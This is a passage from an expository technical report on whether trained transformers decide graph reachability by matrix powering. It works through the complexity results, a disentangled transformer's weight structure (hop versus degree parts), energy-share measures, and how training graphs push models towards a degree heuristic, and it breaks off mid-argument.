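# Do transformers learn matrix powering to decide reachability, and how can a trained model be tested for it?

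## Reachability, matrix powers and what a transformer layer can compute

Reachability is the basic graph theory problem of deciding whether a route leads from one given node to another in a network of nodes joined by edges. It arises in network security, route planning, chip design and multi-step reasoning. In reasoning, for example, "a implies b" and "b implies c" can be treated as edges, and deciding whether a implies c means checking for a route from a to c. A textbook method solves the problem for all pairs of nodes at once by writing the edges as a table, or matrix, and multiplying it by itself. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, consist largely of matrix multiplications, and theorists have proved that a transformer could carry out this method. Since 2024, researchers have examined the internals of a range of trained transformers to find out whether they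 do.

### Graphs, walks and powers of a matrix

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In an undirected graph, an edge works both ways. In a directed graph, it has a start and an end, so node i may reach node j while j cannot reach i. A walk is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next, and its length is the number of edges it uses. A path is a walk that visits no node twice. The difference does not matter for reachability, because a walk between two nodes exists exactly when a path does. *Connected vertices*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Meyer, 2013), gives a short proof. If the shortest walk between two nodes visited a node twice, cutting out the loop would leave a shorter walk, so the shortest walk must be a path.

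The distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest path between them. An undirected graph consists of one or more components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another and no other nodes. The graph's diameter is the largest distance between two nodes in the same component. Textbooks often define the diameter of a graph with several components as infinite, but this report keeps it finite, as does *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Reachability in undirected graphs is usually called connectivity.

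The adjacency matrix A of a graph with n nodes is an n × n table with a 1 in row i, column j if an edge leads from i to j, and a 0 otherwise. People often also give every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, which puts 1s on the diagonal.

The entry of A² in row i, column j is the sum, over every node m, of the entry of A for (i, m) times the entry for (m, j). Each term equals 1 only when one edge leads from i to m and another from m to j, so the sum counts the two-step walks from i to j. By the same reasoning, the entries of Aᵏ count the walks of length k. Jokić and Van Mieghem (2022) start from this fact in *Number of paths in a graph* and add that paths make up a fairly small part of all walks, which is why counting paths is much harder than counting walks.

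Take a chain of five nodes, 1–2–3–4–5, with self-loops. The table gives each node's row in three of the powers.

| From node | A | A² | A⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 9, 12, 9, 4, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 12, 18, 16, 10, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 9, 16, 19, 16, 9 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 4, 10, 16, 18, 12 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 9, 12, 9 |

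The positive entries spread outwards from the diagonal. A has 13 of them, A² has 19, and A⁴ has all 25, as expected when every node can reach every other. The 1 at the end of the first row of A⁴ counts the only four-step walk from one end of the graph to the other.

Without the self-loops, A⁴ would count walks of exactly four steps. Each step along the chain switches between odd and even nodes, so the entry for the neighbours 1 and 2 would be zero. Self-loops let a walk stay at the same node for a step, so an entry of Aᵏ is nonzero whenever one node can reach the other in at most k steps.

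Computing A⁴ by repeated squaring took two multiplications, A times A and then A² times A². After m squarings, the matrix has a positive entry for every pair of nodes at distance 2ᵐ or less, so a graph of diameter D needs about log₂ D multiplications, rounded up. A chain of 1,000 nodes has diameter 999, so ten squarings are enough, while multiplying by A one step at a time would take 998 multiplications.

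Deciding reachability does not require the counts. The Boolean product replaces "add up the products" with "is there any node k for which both entries are 1?" It marks the same pairs as the counting version because non-negative numbers cannot cancel when added. For the same reason, a weighted sum of A, A², A³ and so on has positive entries in the right places for any positive weights. We therefore should not expect a trained network to contain the exact integers in the table; the pattern of positive entries identifies the method. If some weights are negative, terms can cancel and the pattern may be lost.

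Another calculation gives much the same answers with less work. To find only what node 1 can reach, one can start with a list that has a 1 for node 1 and 0s elsewhere, and multiply it by A repeatedly. The list becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), then (2, 2, 1, 0, 0), then (4, 5, 3, 1, 0), then (9, 12, 9, 4, 1). These are the first rows of A, A², A³ and A⁴, found without computing the other rows. MathWorld's *Walk Matrix* page describes a variant that starts with a list of all 1s and counts the walks that begin at each node; for the chain and two steps, the counts are 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes far less work than multiplying two matrices, but it advances only one edge at a time. Jumping from four steps to eight requires the full matrix A⁴, because one needs to know where every node on the way leads in four steps.

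Researchers in parallel computing call this tradeoff the transitive closure bottleneck. The transitive closure is the complete record of which nodes can reach which. *$\tilde{O}(1)$-Depth Parallel Reachability Faster than Transitive Closure* (Kogan and Parter, 2026) says that using very few parallel steps to find what one starting node can reach has required computing the closure for all pairs, typically by repeated squaring. Its algorithm partly avoids this. It adds shortcut edges from nodes to others they can already reach until every reachable pair is connected by a short path, and it finds those shortcuts without computing the whole closure. The work grows roughly as $T^{1.186}$, where $T$ is the number of reachable pairs, compared with $T^{1.346}$ for the best known closure algorithm. The algorithm still relies on matrix multiplication, but applies it to many smaller pieces of the graph.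 For transformers, this suggests that a quick answer about one pair of nodes is only weak evidence that the model computed the answer for all pairs.

### Attention as a matrix product

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In text these are words or parts of words, but for a graph the experimenter has to choose what each token represents. Sanford and Fatemi (2024), in the Google Research post *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms*, turn each node's number into a token and each edge into a pair of tokens, and put the question at the end. Ye and colleagues use one token per node, containing that node's row of A. The choice affects what one can conclude later, because the second format gives the model the matrix directly, while a model that gets a list of edges must first assemble something equivalent.

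The network represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Stack these vectors, one row per token, and the result is a matrix X, the hidden state. Each layer computes a new X from the old one, mainly by means of attention. In the definition of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, an attention head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(X)\,K(X)^{\top}\big)\,V(X).$$

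Here Q, K and V turn each row of X into three vectors, the query, the key and the value. Multiplying queries by keys produces a table with one score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each token then receives an average of the value vectors, weighted by its row of the table. A layer usually has several heads, adds their output to X, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. In a causal transformer, the kind that generates text, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones.

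An ordinary neural network layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of learned numbers, and no fixed matrix will square an arbitrary A. Attention multiplies two matrices that both come from the input. If the input X equals A, the Q, K and V projections leave it unchanged, and there is no softmax, the head computes AAᵀA, which is A³ for an undirected graph. The simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues works almost exactly like this, so its reach can triple with every layer, to a distance of 3ᴸ after L layers.

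Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so a zero in the matrix does not stay zero, and it rescales each row. Theorists often deal with this small mismatch by idealising attention. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) assumes that each head spreads its weight evenly over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. A real model can approximate this by making its scores large.

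### How many layers connectivity needs

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps. Complexity theorists have shown that such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits with majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Most of them believe that graph connectivity is outside TC⁰. If so, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it for graphs of every size, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that letting the model's width grow polynomially with input length does not help.

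Letting the depth grow does help, and very little growth is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal build a transformer that decides reachability, directed or undirected, by repeated squaring in its yes/no form. Its input is the adjacency matrix, one token per entry, followed by n³ blank padding tokens and the two nodes in question. Each matrix token keeps a truth value $B_\ell(i,j)$: does a path of length at most $2^\ell$ lead from i to j? Each padding token stands for a triple of nodes and keeps a value $C_\ell(i,k,j)$: do two such paths of half that length meet at k? The two kinds of value take turns:

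$$C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \iff B_\ell(i,k)\ \text{and}\ B_\ell(k,j), \qquad B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j)\ \text{for some } k.$$

In one layer, each padding token computes its C value by looking up two matrix tokens. In the next layer, each matrix token computes its B value by averaging over its n padding tokens to check whether any holds a yes. On the five-node chain, B₀, B₁ and B₂ mark the positive entries of A, A² and A⁴.

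The first 17 layers work out which token stands for which entry, the two-layer block then repeats log₂ n times (rounded up), and a last layer reads off the answer. That makes 24 layers for five nodes and 32 for 128 nodes. Depth therefore grows slowly, but 128 nodes require about 2.1 million blank tokens as padding. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it isn't a practical way to build a graph solver.

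Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky reach logarithmic depth in a different way. They show that a transformer can simulate massively parallel computation, a model in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds, using about one layer per round. A known parallel algorithm finds the connected components of an undirected graph in a number of rounds proportional to log D, where D is the diameter, so a transformer of that depth can too. The transformer needs no padding, and its width can grow more slowly than any fixed root of the input length. However, the proof makes the strong assumption that the feed-forward network can compute any function of a single token. Since the parallel algorithm is not repeated squaring, a trained model whose reach doubles with each extra layer is not necessarily powering a matrix.

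Sanford and colleagues prove that logarithmic depth is also necessary under two conditions. The first is that the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true. It states that no massively parallel algorithm with small memories can distinguish a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes in fewer than about log N rounds. The conjecture is unproven but is a standard assumption in the study of massively parallel computation. The second condition is that the transformer is narrow, with a total width clearly below D. This condition is needed because if one token's vector can hold the entire graph, attention can gather the graph there in a single step, and the feed-forward network can do the remaining computation.

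Reachability is harder in directed graphs. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the Google post, groups graph problems by the size of transformer they need. Narrow models of logarithmic depth can solve connectivity, but the paper's construction for directed reachability and shortest paths needs a width somewhat above the square root of the input length. The paper leaves open whether padding tokens could replace that width. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which handles directed graphs with padding and a fixed width, suggests that they can, though the two formal models differ in some details.

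### Why training may not find the algorithm

Each of these theorems gives a setting of the weights, but training may not find it. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each of which lowers the error on some examples. If a crude rule lowers the error sooner than the algorithm does, training moves the weights towards the crude rule and may never move them away again.

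In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on random directed graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, asking about pairs of nodes that were either disconnected or at most four steps apart. It passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Further tests suggested that it used a shortcut based on node degree (a node's number of edges), since a node with many edges is more likely to be connected to any other. They then designed a task on which degrees are useless. The graph is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two separate cycles of n nodes, and the question concerns two nodes that are either n steps apart on the single cycle or on different cycles. Every node has the same degree in both cases, and any n − 1 edges look the same in both. A model of 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7 (14 nodes).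 The time to learn grew roughly exponentially with n for larger models as well. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently begin to learn a task only if some small, fixed number of input tokens, together with an overall count of tokens, carries information about the answer. Under technical assumptions, they prove that a transformer cannot efficiently begin to learn a variant of the cycle task, where this condition fails.

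*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories of transformers with what small models learn. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, because the latter tend to rest on handcrafted constructions that training may never find. The paper's four-layer causal transformers failed at directed and undirected reachability, even on graphs of eight nodes. The same architecture also failed to learn whether a given edge is present in the graph, a lookup that one layer can do in theory. That task became learnable when the training signal covered every edge instead of only the final answer. The obstacle to learning the lookup was therefore the training rather than a lack of depth, and the same may well be true of reachability.

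Trained transformers sometimes do learn what theory says their depth allows. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained transformers on a chain of lookups in which each answer gives the location of the next lookup. They found that each extra layer roughly doubled the number of lookups a model could learn, up to 16 with six layers, and that the attention patterns resembled their theoretical construction. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found that the depth a model needs to keep track of a sequence of permutations grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Neither task is graph connectivity, for which the results are less encouraging. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to near-perfect accuracy on random graphs of 20 nodes, then tested them on two separate chains of ten nodes each. The share of graphs they got entirely right fell almost to zero, even though two layers are enough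 to handle chains of that length.

### What a correct answer leaves open

High accuracy is therefore compatible with several methods. Besides matrix powering, the experiments have given reason to consider these:

- memorised answers, where the model has stored the results for graphs it met in training;
- the degree heuristic, a yes whenever both nodes have many edges;
- frontier search, which starts at one node and extends the set of nodes reached so far, edge by edge, like the repeated multiplication of a single list above;
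- path merging, which joins the sets of reachable nodes stored at different nodes, layer by layer;
- spectral distances, where the model gives each node coordinates derived from the eigenvectors of a matrix of the graph and judges two nodes by how close together they lie.

The claim that a model "does matrix powering" can mean three things of very different strength. The weakest is that the model gives the same answers as the algorithm, including the wrong ones. For example, a model that performs a fixed number of squarings should succeed up to a certain distance and fail beyond it, however many edges the nodes have. Tests on unusual graphs can provide evidence for or against this claim. They are good at ruling out memorised answers and node degrees as explanations, but poor at distinguishing between two correct algorithms.

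A stronger claim is that the hidden states contain the algorithm's intermediate results, such as the positive entries of A² after an early layer. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains enough information to determine that quantity, but not that the model computed it, because a probe with enough capacity could compute A² from a state that holds only A. Even if the model did compute A², later layers might not use it.

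The strongest claim is that the answer depends causally on those intermediate results. Researchers usually test this by activation patching. They run the model on one graph, replace part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from a run on another graph, and check whether the output changes. In the five-node chain, the entry for nodes 1 and 5 in A² times A² is a sum with only one positive term, which combines the path from 1 to 3 with the path from 3 to 5. Suppose a researcher finds where a model stores "3 reaches 5 in two steps" and patches in the state from a graph that lacks the edge between 4 and 5. If the model squares matrices, its answer for 1 and 5 should change to no, while its answer for 1 and 3 stays yes. A model that searches outwards from node 1 has no such entry to patch.

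## A simplified transformer whose weights show matrix powering

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so after two layers it is hard to tell which layer contributed what. A disentangled transformer instead concatenates each layer's output with the old hidden state, which keeps the contributions separate. Ye, Fu and colleagues adapted this design to graphs in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* (2025). Their model is small enough that one can work out by hand what each group of weights does. They revised the paper in February 2026, retitled it *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, and presented it at ICML 2026.

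### The model

The idea goes back to *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), which constrained a transformer so that each module reads a fixed set of variables from the hidden state and writes its result to its own place. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) defined it formally. Every attention head appends its output to the hidden state, which grows wider with each layer. A single matrix W replaces the query and key projections, and the value projections merge into the final output matrix. The paper proved that such a model can compute the same functions as an attention-only transformer.

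The version for graphs has one token per node. Its hidden state begins as two n × n tables side by side, h₀ = [I, A]. The identity matrix I has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and serves to tell the nodes apart. A is the adjacency matrix with self-loops. Each layer then computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h; W) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h\,W\,h^{\top}\big)\,h$$

and appends the result to h. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, stands in for softmax, so a score of zero stays zero. The width doubles at every layer, from 2n to 4n to 8n. At the end the model adds up all the n × n blocks, and a positive entry in row i, column j means "connected". Training adjusts only the W matrices. For 24 nodes and two layers, these are a 48 × 48 and a 96 × 96 matrix, or 11,520 weights.

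This model is much simpler than a standard transformer. It has no feed-forward networks or softmax, and its output matrix is fixed. The equivalence proof by Nichani and colleagues applies to models with softmax, a causal mask and a trainable output matrix, so it makes the simplified model a plausible stand-in for a standard one but does not cover it exactly. The proof also concerns what the two kinds of model can compute, and training might still lead them to different solutions.

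### One layer by hand

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The attention scores are then h₀h₀ᵀ. In an undirected graph A equals its own transpose, so

$$h_0h_0^{\top} = I\cdot I + A\cdot A = I + A^2.$$

Multiplying these scores by the hidden state gives

$$(I + A^2)\,[\,I,\;A\,] = [\,I + A^2,\;A + A^3\,].$$

The layer divides these two blocks by n and appends them to the old ones. The hidden state now contains A³, and its blocks sum to I + A + (I + A + A² + A³)/n.

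For the chain 1–2–3–4–5, node 1's row of this sum is 3.6, 2.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0. The one-layer model correctly connects node 1 to the nodes up to three edges away but misses node 5, which is four edges away.

The second layer starts from four blocks. Write S for I + A². The scores work out as

$$h_1h_1^{\top} = S + \tfrac{1}{n^2}S^3,$$

whose highest power is A⁶. Multiplying by the last block of the hidden state, (A + A³)/n, produces A⁹. In general, if some block contains Aᵐ, the next layer's output contains A³ᵐ. All the coefficients are positive, so nothing cancels, and after L layers the output has a positive entry for every pair at distance 3ᴸ or less.

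The factor of three arises because attention uses the hidden state three times, as query, key and value. Suppose each node's row records the nodes within r edges of it. The score between nodes i and k is positive when their rows share a node, so i and k can be up to 2r edges apart. Node i then receives the row of node k, which covers nodes up to another r edges away, for a total of 3r. Squaring multiplies only two copies of the matrix, so it doubles the reach.

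A chain of 1,000 nodes therefore needs seven of these layers, compared with ten squarings. The advantage disappears if we count matrix multiplications, because each layer contains two, and two squarings would extend the reach fourfold. Both methods extend the reach much faster than an ordinary graph neural network, in which nodes exchange information only with their neighbours, so each layer adds one edge to the reach. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same tripling for a single attention block applied repeatedly.

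With identity weights, the entries for distant pairs of nodes are tiny. The coefficient of A⁹ is 1/n⁴, and only one nine-step walk joins the two ends of a ten-node chain. In a graph of 20 nodes, that pair gets a score of 1/160,000. The construction only needs the score to be positive, but a small error elsewhere could easily outweigh it. Multiplying both weight matrices by n raises the coefficient to 1. A trained model that does matrix powering should therefore have weights with the pattern of the identity matrix, possibly at a very different scale.

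### Why non-negative weights cannot reach further

With identity weights, the model is correct on every graph of diameter up to 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues also prove that no other nonnegative weights do better. For any such weights and any n ≥ (7/3)·3ᴸ + 2, there is a graph with n nodes and diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which the model gets at least one pair of nodes wrong. The capacity is therefore exactly 3 for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three.

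In the first of the proof's two cases, the model at some point gives a positive attention score to two nodes in different components of some graph. Every number in the calculation is zero or positive, so one can trace this false score back through the layers, keeping a single positive term at each step. The trace involves at most 4·3ᴸ⁻¹ nodes. One can then build a new graph that keeps the traced nodes and the edges they need, and arranges 3ᴸ + 2 of the other nodes in a chain. The false score stays positive because new terms can only add to it. The new graph has diameter 3ᴸ + 1, and the model is wrong about it.

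In the second case, the model never gives a positive score to two nodes in different components, on any graph. Attention can then link nodes i and k only through a node that both their rows record. If the weights also matched i's record of one node with k's record of a different node, the model would give a false positive on some graph where those two nodes are in separate components. The earlier argument about distances therefore applies. Each layer joins three stretches of at most r edges each, so the reach at most triples per layer. A connected pair at distance 3ᴸ + 1 gets a score of zero.

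Together, these cases show that a non-negative model can answer yes for nodes more than 3ᴸ apart only by using a rule that also connects some nodes with no path between them. The proof depends on the weights being non-negative, because with negative weights one term can subtract a false score produced by another, and the argument for the first case fails. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a model with negative weights could reach further.

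### The limit in trained models

To test the limit, Ye and colleagues trained two-layer models on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 24 nodes and three-layer models on ones with 64. (Their appendix gives 20 nodes for the two-layer models.) In these random graphs, each possible edge is present with the same probability, independently of the others. They trained each model on a billion graphs and did not constrain the signs of its weights.

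The experiments tracked the longest distance at which a model, during training, still classified at least 99% of pairs correctly on held-out graphs. Two-layer models were reliable up to distance 9 and no further, and three-layer models up to 27. The theoretical limit therefore held even though the theorem's assumption about signs did not apply. The three-layer experiment also used graphs with 64 nodes, one fewer than the theorem assumes, though 65 is only a sufficient number for the proof.

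These results count against several rival explanations. There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs on 20 labelled nodes, so a model could not have memorized the answers for the held-out graphs from a billion training examples. With two and three layers, a method that starts from A and advances one edge per layer would stop at distances 3 and 4, and one that doubles its reach with each layer would stop at 4 and 8.

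The evidence is weaker because pairs more than 9 or 27 edges apart are rare in random graphs of these sizes, so the models had few chances to learn about them. This scarcity alone seems unlikely to explain why both limits fall on the predicted power of three, but it may have contributed.

The other, more serious weakness is that accuracy at a given distance measures only missed connections, because two nodes at a finite distance are always connected. A model could do well on this measure and still connect many pairs that have no path between them. In the same paper, for example, standard transformers with two layers were also reliable up to distance 9 on random graphs, yet they failed on two ten-node chains and on two separate ten-node cliques, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Cliques require no powering, because A already contains the right answer for every pair.

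Matrix powering therefore predicts a limit at 3ᴸ, but a model can show that limit while partly relying on another mechanism. In the disentangled transformer, one can look for that mechanism in the weights.

### Two kinds of weight: hops and degrees

Renumbering a graph's nodes changes the order of the correct connectivity answers but not the answers themselves. Ye and colleagues work out what W must look like when every layer of a non-negative model has this symmetry.

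Divide W into blocks of size n × n. Renumbering can move any diagonal position of a block to any other diagonal position, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. By the same argument, all the off-diagonal entries must be equal. Two numbers therefore describe a whole block, which has the form λI + γJ, where J is the matrix with a 1 in every position. For three nodes, a block is

$$\lambda I + \gamma J = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda+\gamma & \gamma & \gamma \\ \gamma & \lambda+\gamma & \gamma \\ \gamma & \gamma & \lambda+\gamma \end{pmatrix}.$$

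Now collect the λ values of all the blocks in a small matrix Λ, for "local", and the γ values in a small matrix Γ, for "global". (The paper names them A and B, which invites confusion with the adjacency matrix.) The weight matrix is then

$$W = \Lambda\otimes I + \Gamma\otimes J.$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. In the first layer the hidden state has two blocks, so Λ and Γ are 2 × 2 and

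$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_{11}I + \gamma_{11}J & \lambda_{12}I + \gamma_{12}J \\ \lambda_{21}I + \gamma_{21}J & \lambda_{22}I + \gamma_{22}J \end{pmatrix}.$$

With eight nodes, the symmetry reduces 256 weights to eight numbers.

The two parts of W do very different things. With h₀ = [I, A], the I part contributes the scores

$$\lambda_{11}I + (\lambda_{12}+\lambda_{21})A + \lambda_{22}A^2,$$

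which are powers of the adjacency matrix. The J part adds up each node's row before comparing nodes. A row of I sums to 1, and a row of A sums to the node's degree d, counting its self-loop. The J part therefore gives nodes i and j the score

$$\gamma_{11} + \gamma_{12}d_j + \gamma_{21}d_i + \gamma_{22}d_id_j.$$

This depends on how many edges each node has, and not at all on where those edges lead.

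Removing one edge from the five-node chain shows how A² differs from the product of degrees. In the full chain, the A² entry for nodes 2 and 4 is 1, because one two-step walk joins them, and the product of their degrees is 3 × 3 = 9. Without the edge between 3 and 4, nodes 2 and 4 are in separate components. The A² entry correctly falls to 0, but the product of the degrees falls only to 3 × 2 = 6.

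In later layers the hidden state has more blocks, X₁, X₂ and so on, and the scores have the same structure:

$$\sum_{p,q}\lambda_{pq}X_pX_q^{\top} + \sum_{p,q}\gamma_{pq}u_pu_q^{\top},$$

where u_p lists the row sums of X_p. An entry of the first sum is positive only if two nodes' rows have a node in common. Hops therefore combine into longer hops, and if the blocks contain no positive entries between components, neither do the scores. The second sum contains products of degrees and of more refined versions of degree. For example, when the first layer multiplies the scores d_i d_j by A, the result for i and j is the degree of i times the number of two-step walks that start at j. Such numbers are the basis of the degree heuristic, which works well on random graphs but is useless on two cliques of equal size, where every node has the same degree.

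The weights can also show that a model is not fully correct. Ye and colleagues consider a non-negative model that is unaffected by renumbering and, on every graph, gives positive output to exactly the pairs within distance 3ᴸ. They prove that the symmetric part of each W (its average with its own transpose) has no J part, apart from weights that never affect the output. A J part that does affect the symmetric scores therefore means that the model fails on some graph.

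A one-layer model started with random weights and was trained with plain gradient descent on 4,096 random eight-node graphs with an edge probability of 0.2. Its weight matrix was not constrained to the predicted form, Λ⊗I + Γ⊗J, but ended up close to it, as did the matrices of two-layer and three-layer models. How much of the J part remains after training depends on the training graphs.

### Energy share and its limits as a measure

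To follow the two parts during training, Ye and colleagues use a quantity they call energy share. They first find the matrices Λ̂ and Γ̂ for which Λ̂⊗I + Γ̂⊗J comes closest to the trained W, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences. In each block, this makes γ̂ the average off-diagonal entry and λ̂ the average diagonal entry minus γ̂. The energy share of the I part is

$$\frac{\langle W,\;\hat\Lambda\otimes I\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}.$$

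The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. The denominator is the sum of the squared entries of W. The share of the J part has the same form, with Γ̂⊗J in place of Λ̂⊗I. The two shares add up to 1 if W fits the pattern perfectly, and any shortfall is the fraction of the squared weights that fits neither part.

In the one-layer model, the I share grew during training, while the J share first rose and then fell. In a related experiment, models made no errors on graphs of two separate chains when the I share was above roughly 90%. The measure works as a rough indicator, but its values are easy to misread.

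One difficulty is that I and J overlap. Two matrices are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives zero, and for I and J the sum is n. For a single block λI + γJ, the I share is

$$\frac{\lambda^2+\lambda\gamma}{\lambda^2+2\lambda\gamma+n\gamma^2}.$$

The definition splits the term 2λγ in the denominator equally between the two parts because it belongs to both. If λ and γ have opposite signs, that term is negative, and one share can exceed 100% while the other falls below zero. With eight nodes, λ = 1 and γ = −0.1, the I share is 102% and the J share is −2%. Such values could occur because training allowed negative weights.

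Yang and colleagues avoid the overlap in their looped model by using E = J/n and F = I − E, which are orthogonal, so the energies separate cleanly. However, this splits the weights differently. The identity matrix equals E + F, and with eight nodes, one eighth of its energy lies in E. Weights that do only matrix powering would therefore get 87.5% on F, compared with 100% on Ye and colleagues' measure.

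The I share also depends on the size of the graph. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.05, it is 94% for eight nodes and 83% for 64, because J has n² nonzero entries and I has only n. The 90% figure was observed in particular models, and there is therefore no reason to expect the same threshold for larger graphs.

A part with a small share of the weights can also have a large effect on the output. Suppose there are eight nodes and the first layer has λ₂₂ = 1 and γ₂₂ = 0.05, with all other coefficients zero. The I part then has 94% of the energy and the J part 6%. If the graph is two separate four-node cliques, every degree is 4, so the J part adds 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to every score. The I part adds 4 to scores within a clique, where the J part is therefore about a sixth of the total. It adds nothing to scores between the cliques, which come entirely from the J part. If any positive output means "connected",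 the model gets all 16 pairs between the cliques wrong. Trained models may tolerate a small J part better than this, for instance if negative weights cancel it, but the share can't be used to tell whether they do.

Even an I share of 100% does not establish matrix powering, because the entries of Λ extend the reach by different amounts. The table shows what the first layer appends to the hidden state when only one entry of Λ is positive and Γ is zero.

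| Positive entry | Attention scores | Appended blocks, up to scale | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁₁ | I | I, A | 1 edge |
| λ₁₂ or λ₂₁ | A | A, A² | 2 edges |
| λ₂₂ | A² | A², A³ | 3 edges |

All three cases have an I share of 100%, even the first, where each node attends only to itself and the layer only copies what was already there. A high I share indicates that a layer keeps separate components apart. To find out whether the layer also combines hops, one has to examine Λ or measure the reach.

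In a model with several layers, a J part in the first layer can produce positive entries between separate components. The second layer then combines these entries like any others into longer false connections, even if its own weights have no J part. Each layer's share describes only that layer's weights, so it does not capture this effect. Subtracting Γ̂⊗J from every layer of a trained model and counting how many answers change would measure the J part's influence more directly.

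## Which training graphs lead to matrix powering

Ye and colleagues turned to the disentangled transformer to explain why their standard two-layer transformer failed on graphs made of two ten-node chains and on graphs made of two ten-node cliques. They had trained the standard model on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08. Its exact-match accuracy, the share of graphs on which all 400 entries of the connectivity table are right, was almost perfect on new random graphs but close to zero on both tests. Neither a broad search over training settings nor adding layers helped. Two layers are enough for both tests, so a lack of depth can't explain the failure.

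The degree heuristic is a plausible explanation because it works well on the sparse training graphs. A node has 1.5 neighbours on average, about four of the 20 nodes have none, and one component is usually much larger than the others. Two nodes with several edges each are probably both in that component. In the two chains, almost every node has two neighbours, so degrees help as little as they do on the two cliques.

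However, the model can't have learned only the heuristic. Many of the training graphs contain a separate pair of nodes joined by a single edge, and these nodes have the same degree as those at the tips of the large component. A model that looked only at degrees would get such graphs wrong, so its accuracy would be far from perfect. The trained model must therefore follow edges to a large extent and rely on something cruder for the rest.

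Exact-match accuracy is also a strict measure, because one wrong entry makes the whole graph count as wrong. A model that got 99% of entries right, with independent errors, would get only about 2% of 20-node graphs fully right. The scores near zero mean that the model has no fully correct method for chains and cliques, but they don't measure how many entries it gets wrong. The test graphs were also atypical. Only about three in a billion random graphs of this kind consist of two ten-node chains, and two ten-node cliques would practically never occur.

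### How training strengthens or weakens the heuristic

Ye and colleagues explain the failure by asking how each training graph changes the two parts of the weights, the I part that combines hops and the J part that compares degrees. For the analysis they turn the model's score Z for a pair of nodes into a probability of being connected,

$$\phi(Z) = 1 - e^{-\alpha Z},$$

where α is a positive constant, and use the standard cross-entropy loss. The loss then pushes on the two kinds of pair differently. For a pair with no path, it pushes the score down with a constant force α. For a connected pair, it pushes the score up with force α(1 − φ)/φ, which is very large while the model thinks a connection unlikely and fades to nothing as φ approaches 1.

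Increasing the J part raises scores for connected and unconnected pairs alike. Write D for the amount by which a small increase raises the score of a given pair. The slope of the loss is then

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{no path}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{path}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\Big],$$

averaged over the training graphs. The first sum is the penalty for false connections, and the second is the reward for raising the scores of true ones. Training strengthens the J part when the reward is larger and weakens it when the penalty is larger.

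At the start of training, the model gives low scores to nearly all connected pairs, so the reward is large and both parts of the weights grow. In the one-layer model on eight-node graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. Once the easy connected pairs have high scores, their share of the reward shrinks and the false connections begin to affect training. How the J part changes after that depends on the training graphs.

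In a model without a J part, increasing the I part raises scores only for connected pairs within the model's reach, so it never increases the loss. Only the J part can raise the scores of connected pairs that are farther apart than that.

Three eight-node graphs illustrate the balance. The example assumes a one-layer model, which reaches three edges, with no J part yet and high scores already for every pair within reach. A small increase in γ₂₂ raises the score of the pair (i, j) in proportion to dᵢ(dⱼ + sⱼ), where d is a node's degree, counting its self-loop, and s is the number of two-step walks starting there. Pairs out of reach score zero, which would make their reward infinite, so Ye and colleagues replace φ(0) = 0 with a small number ε. With ε = 0.01, each such pair has a weight of 99.

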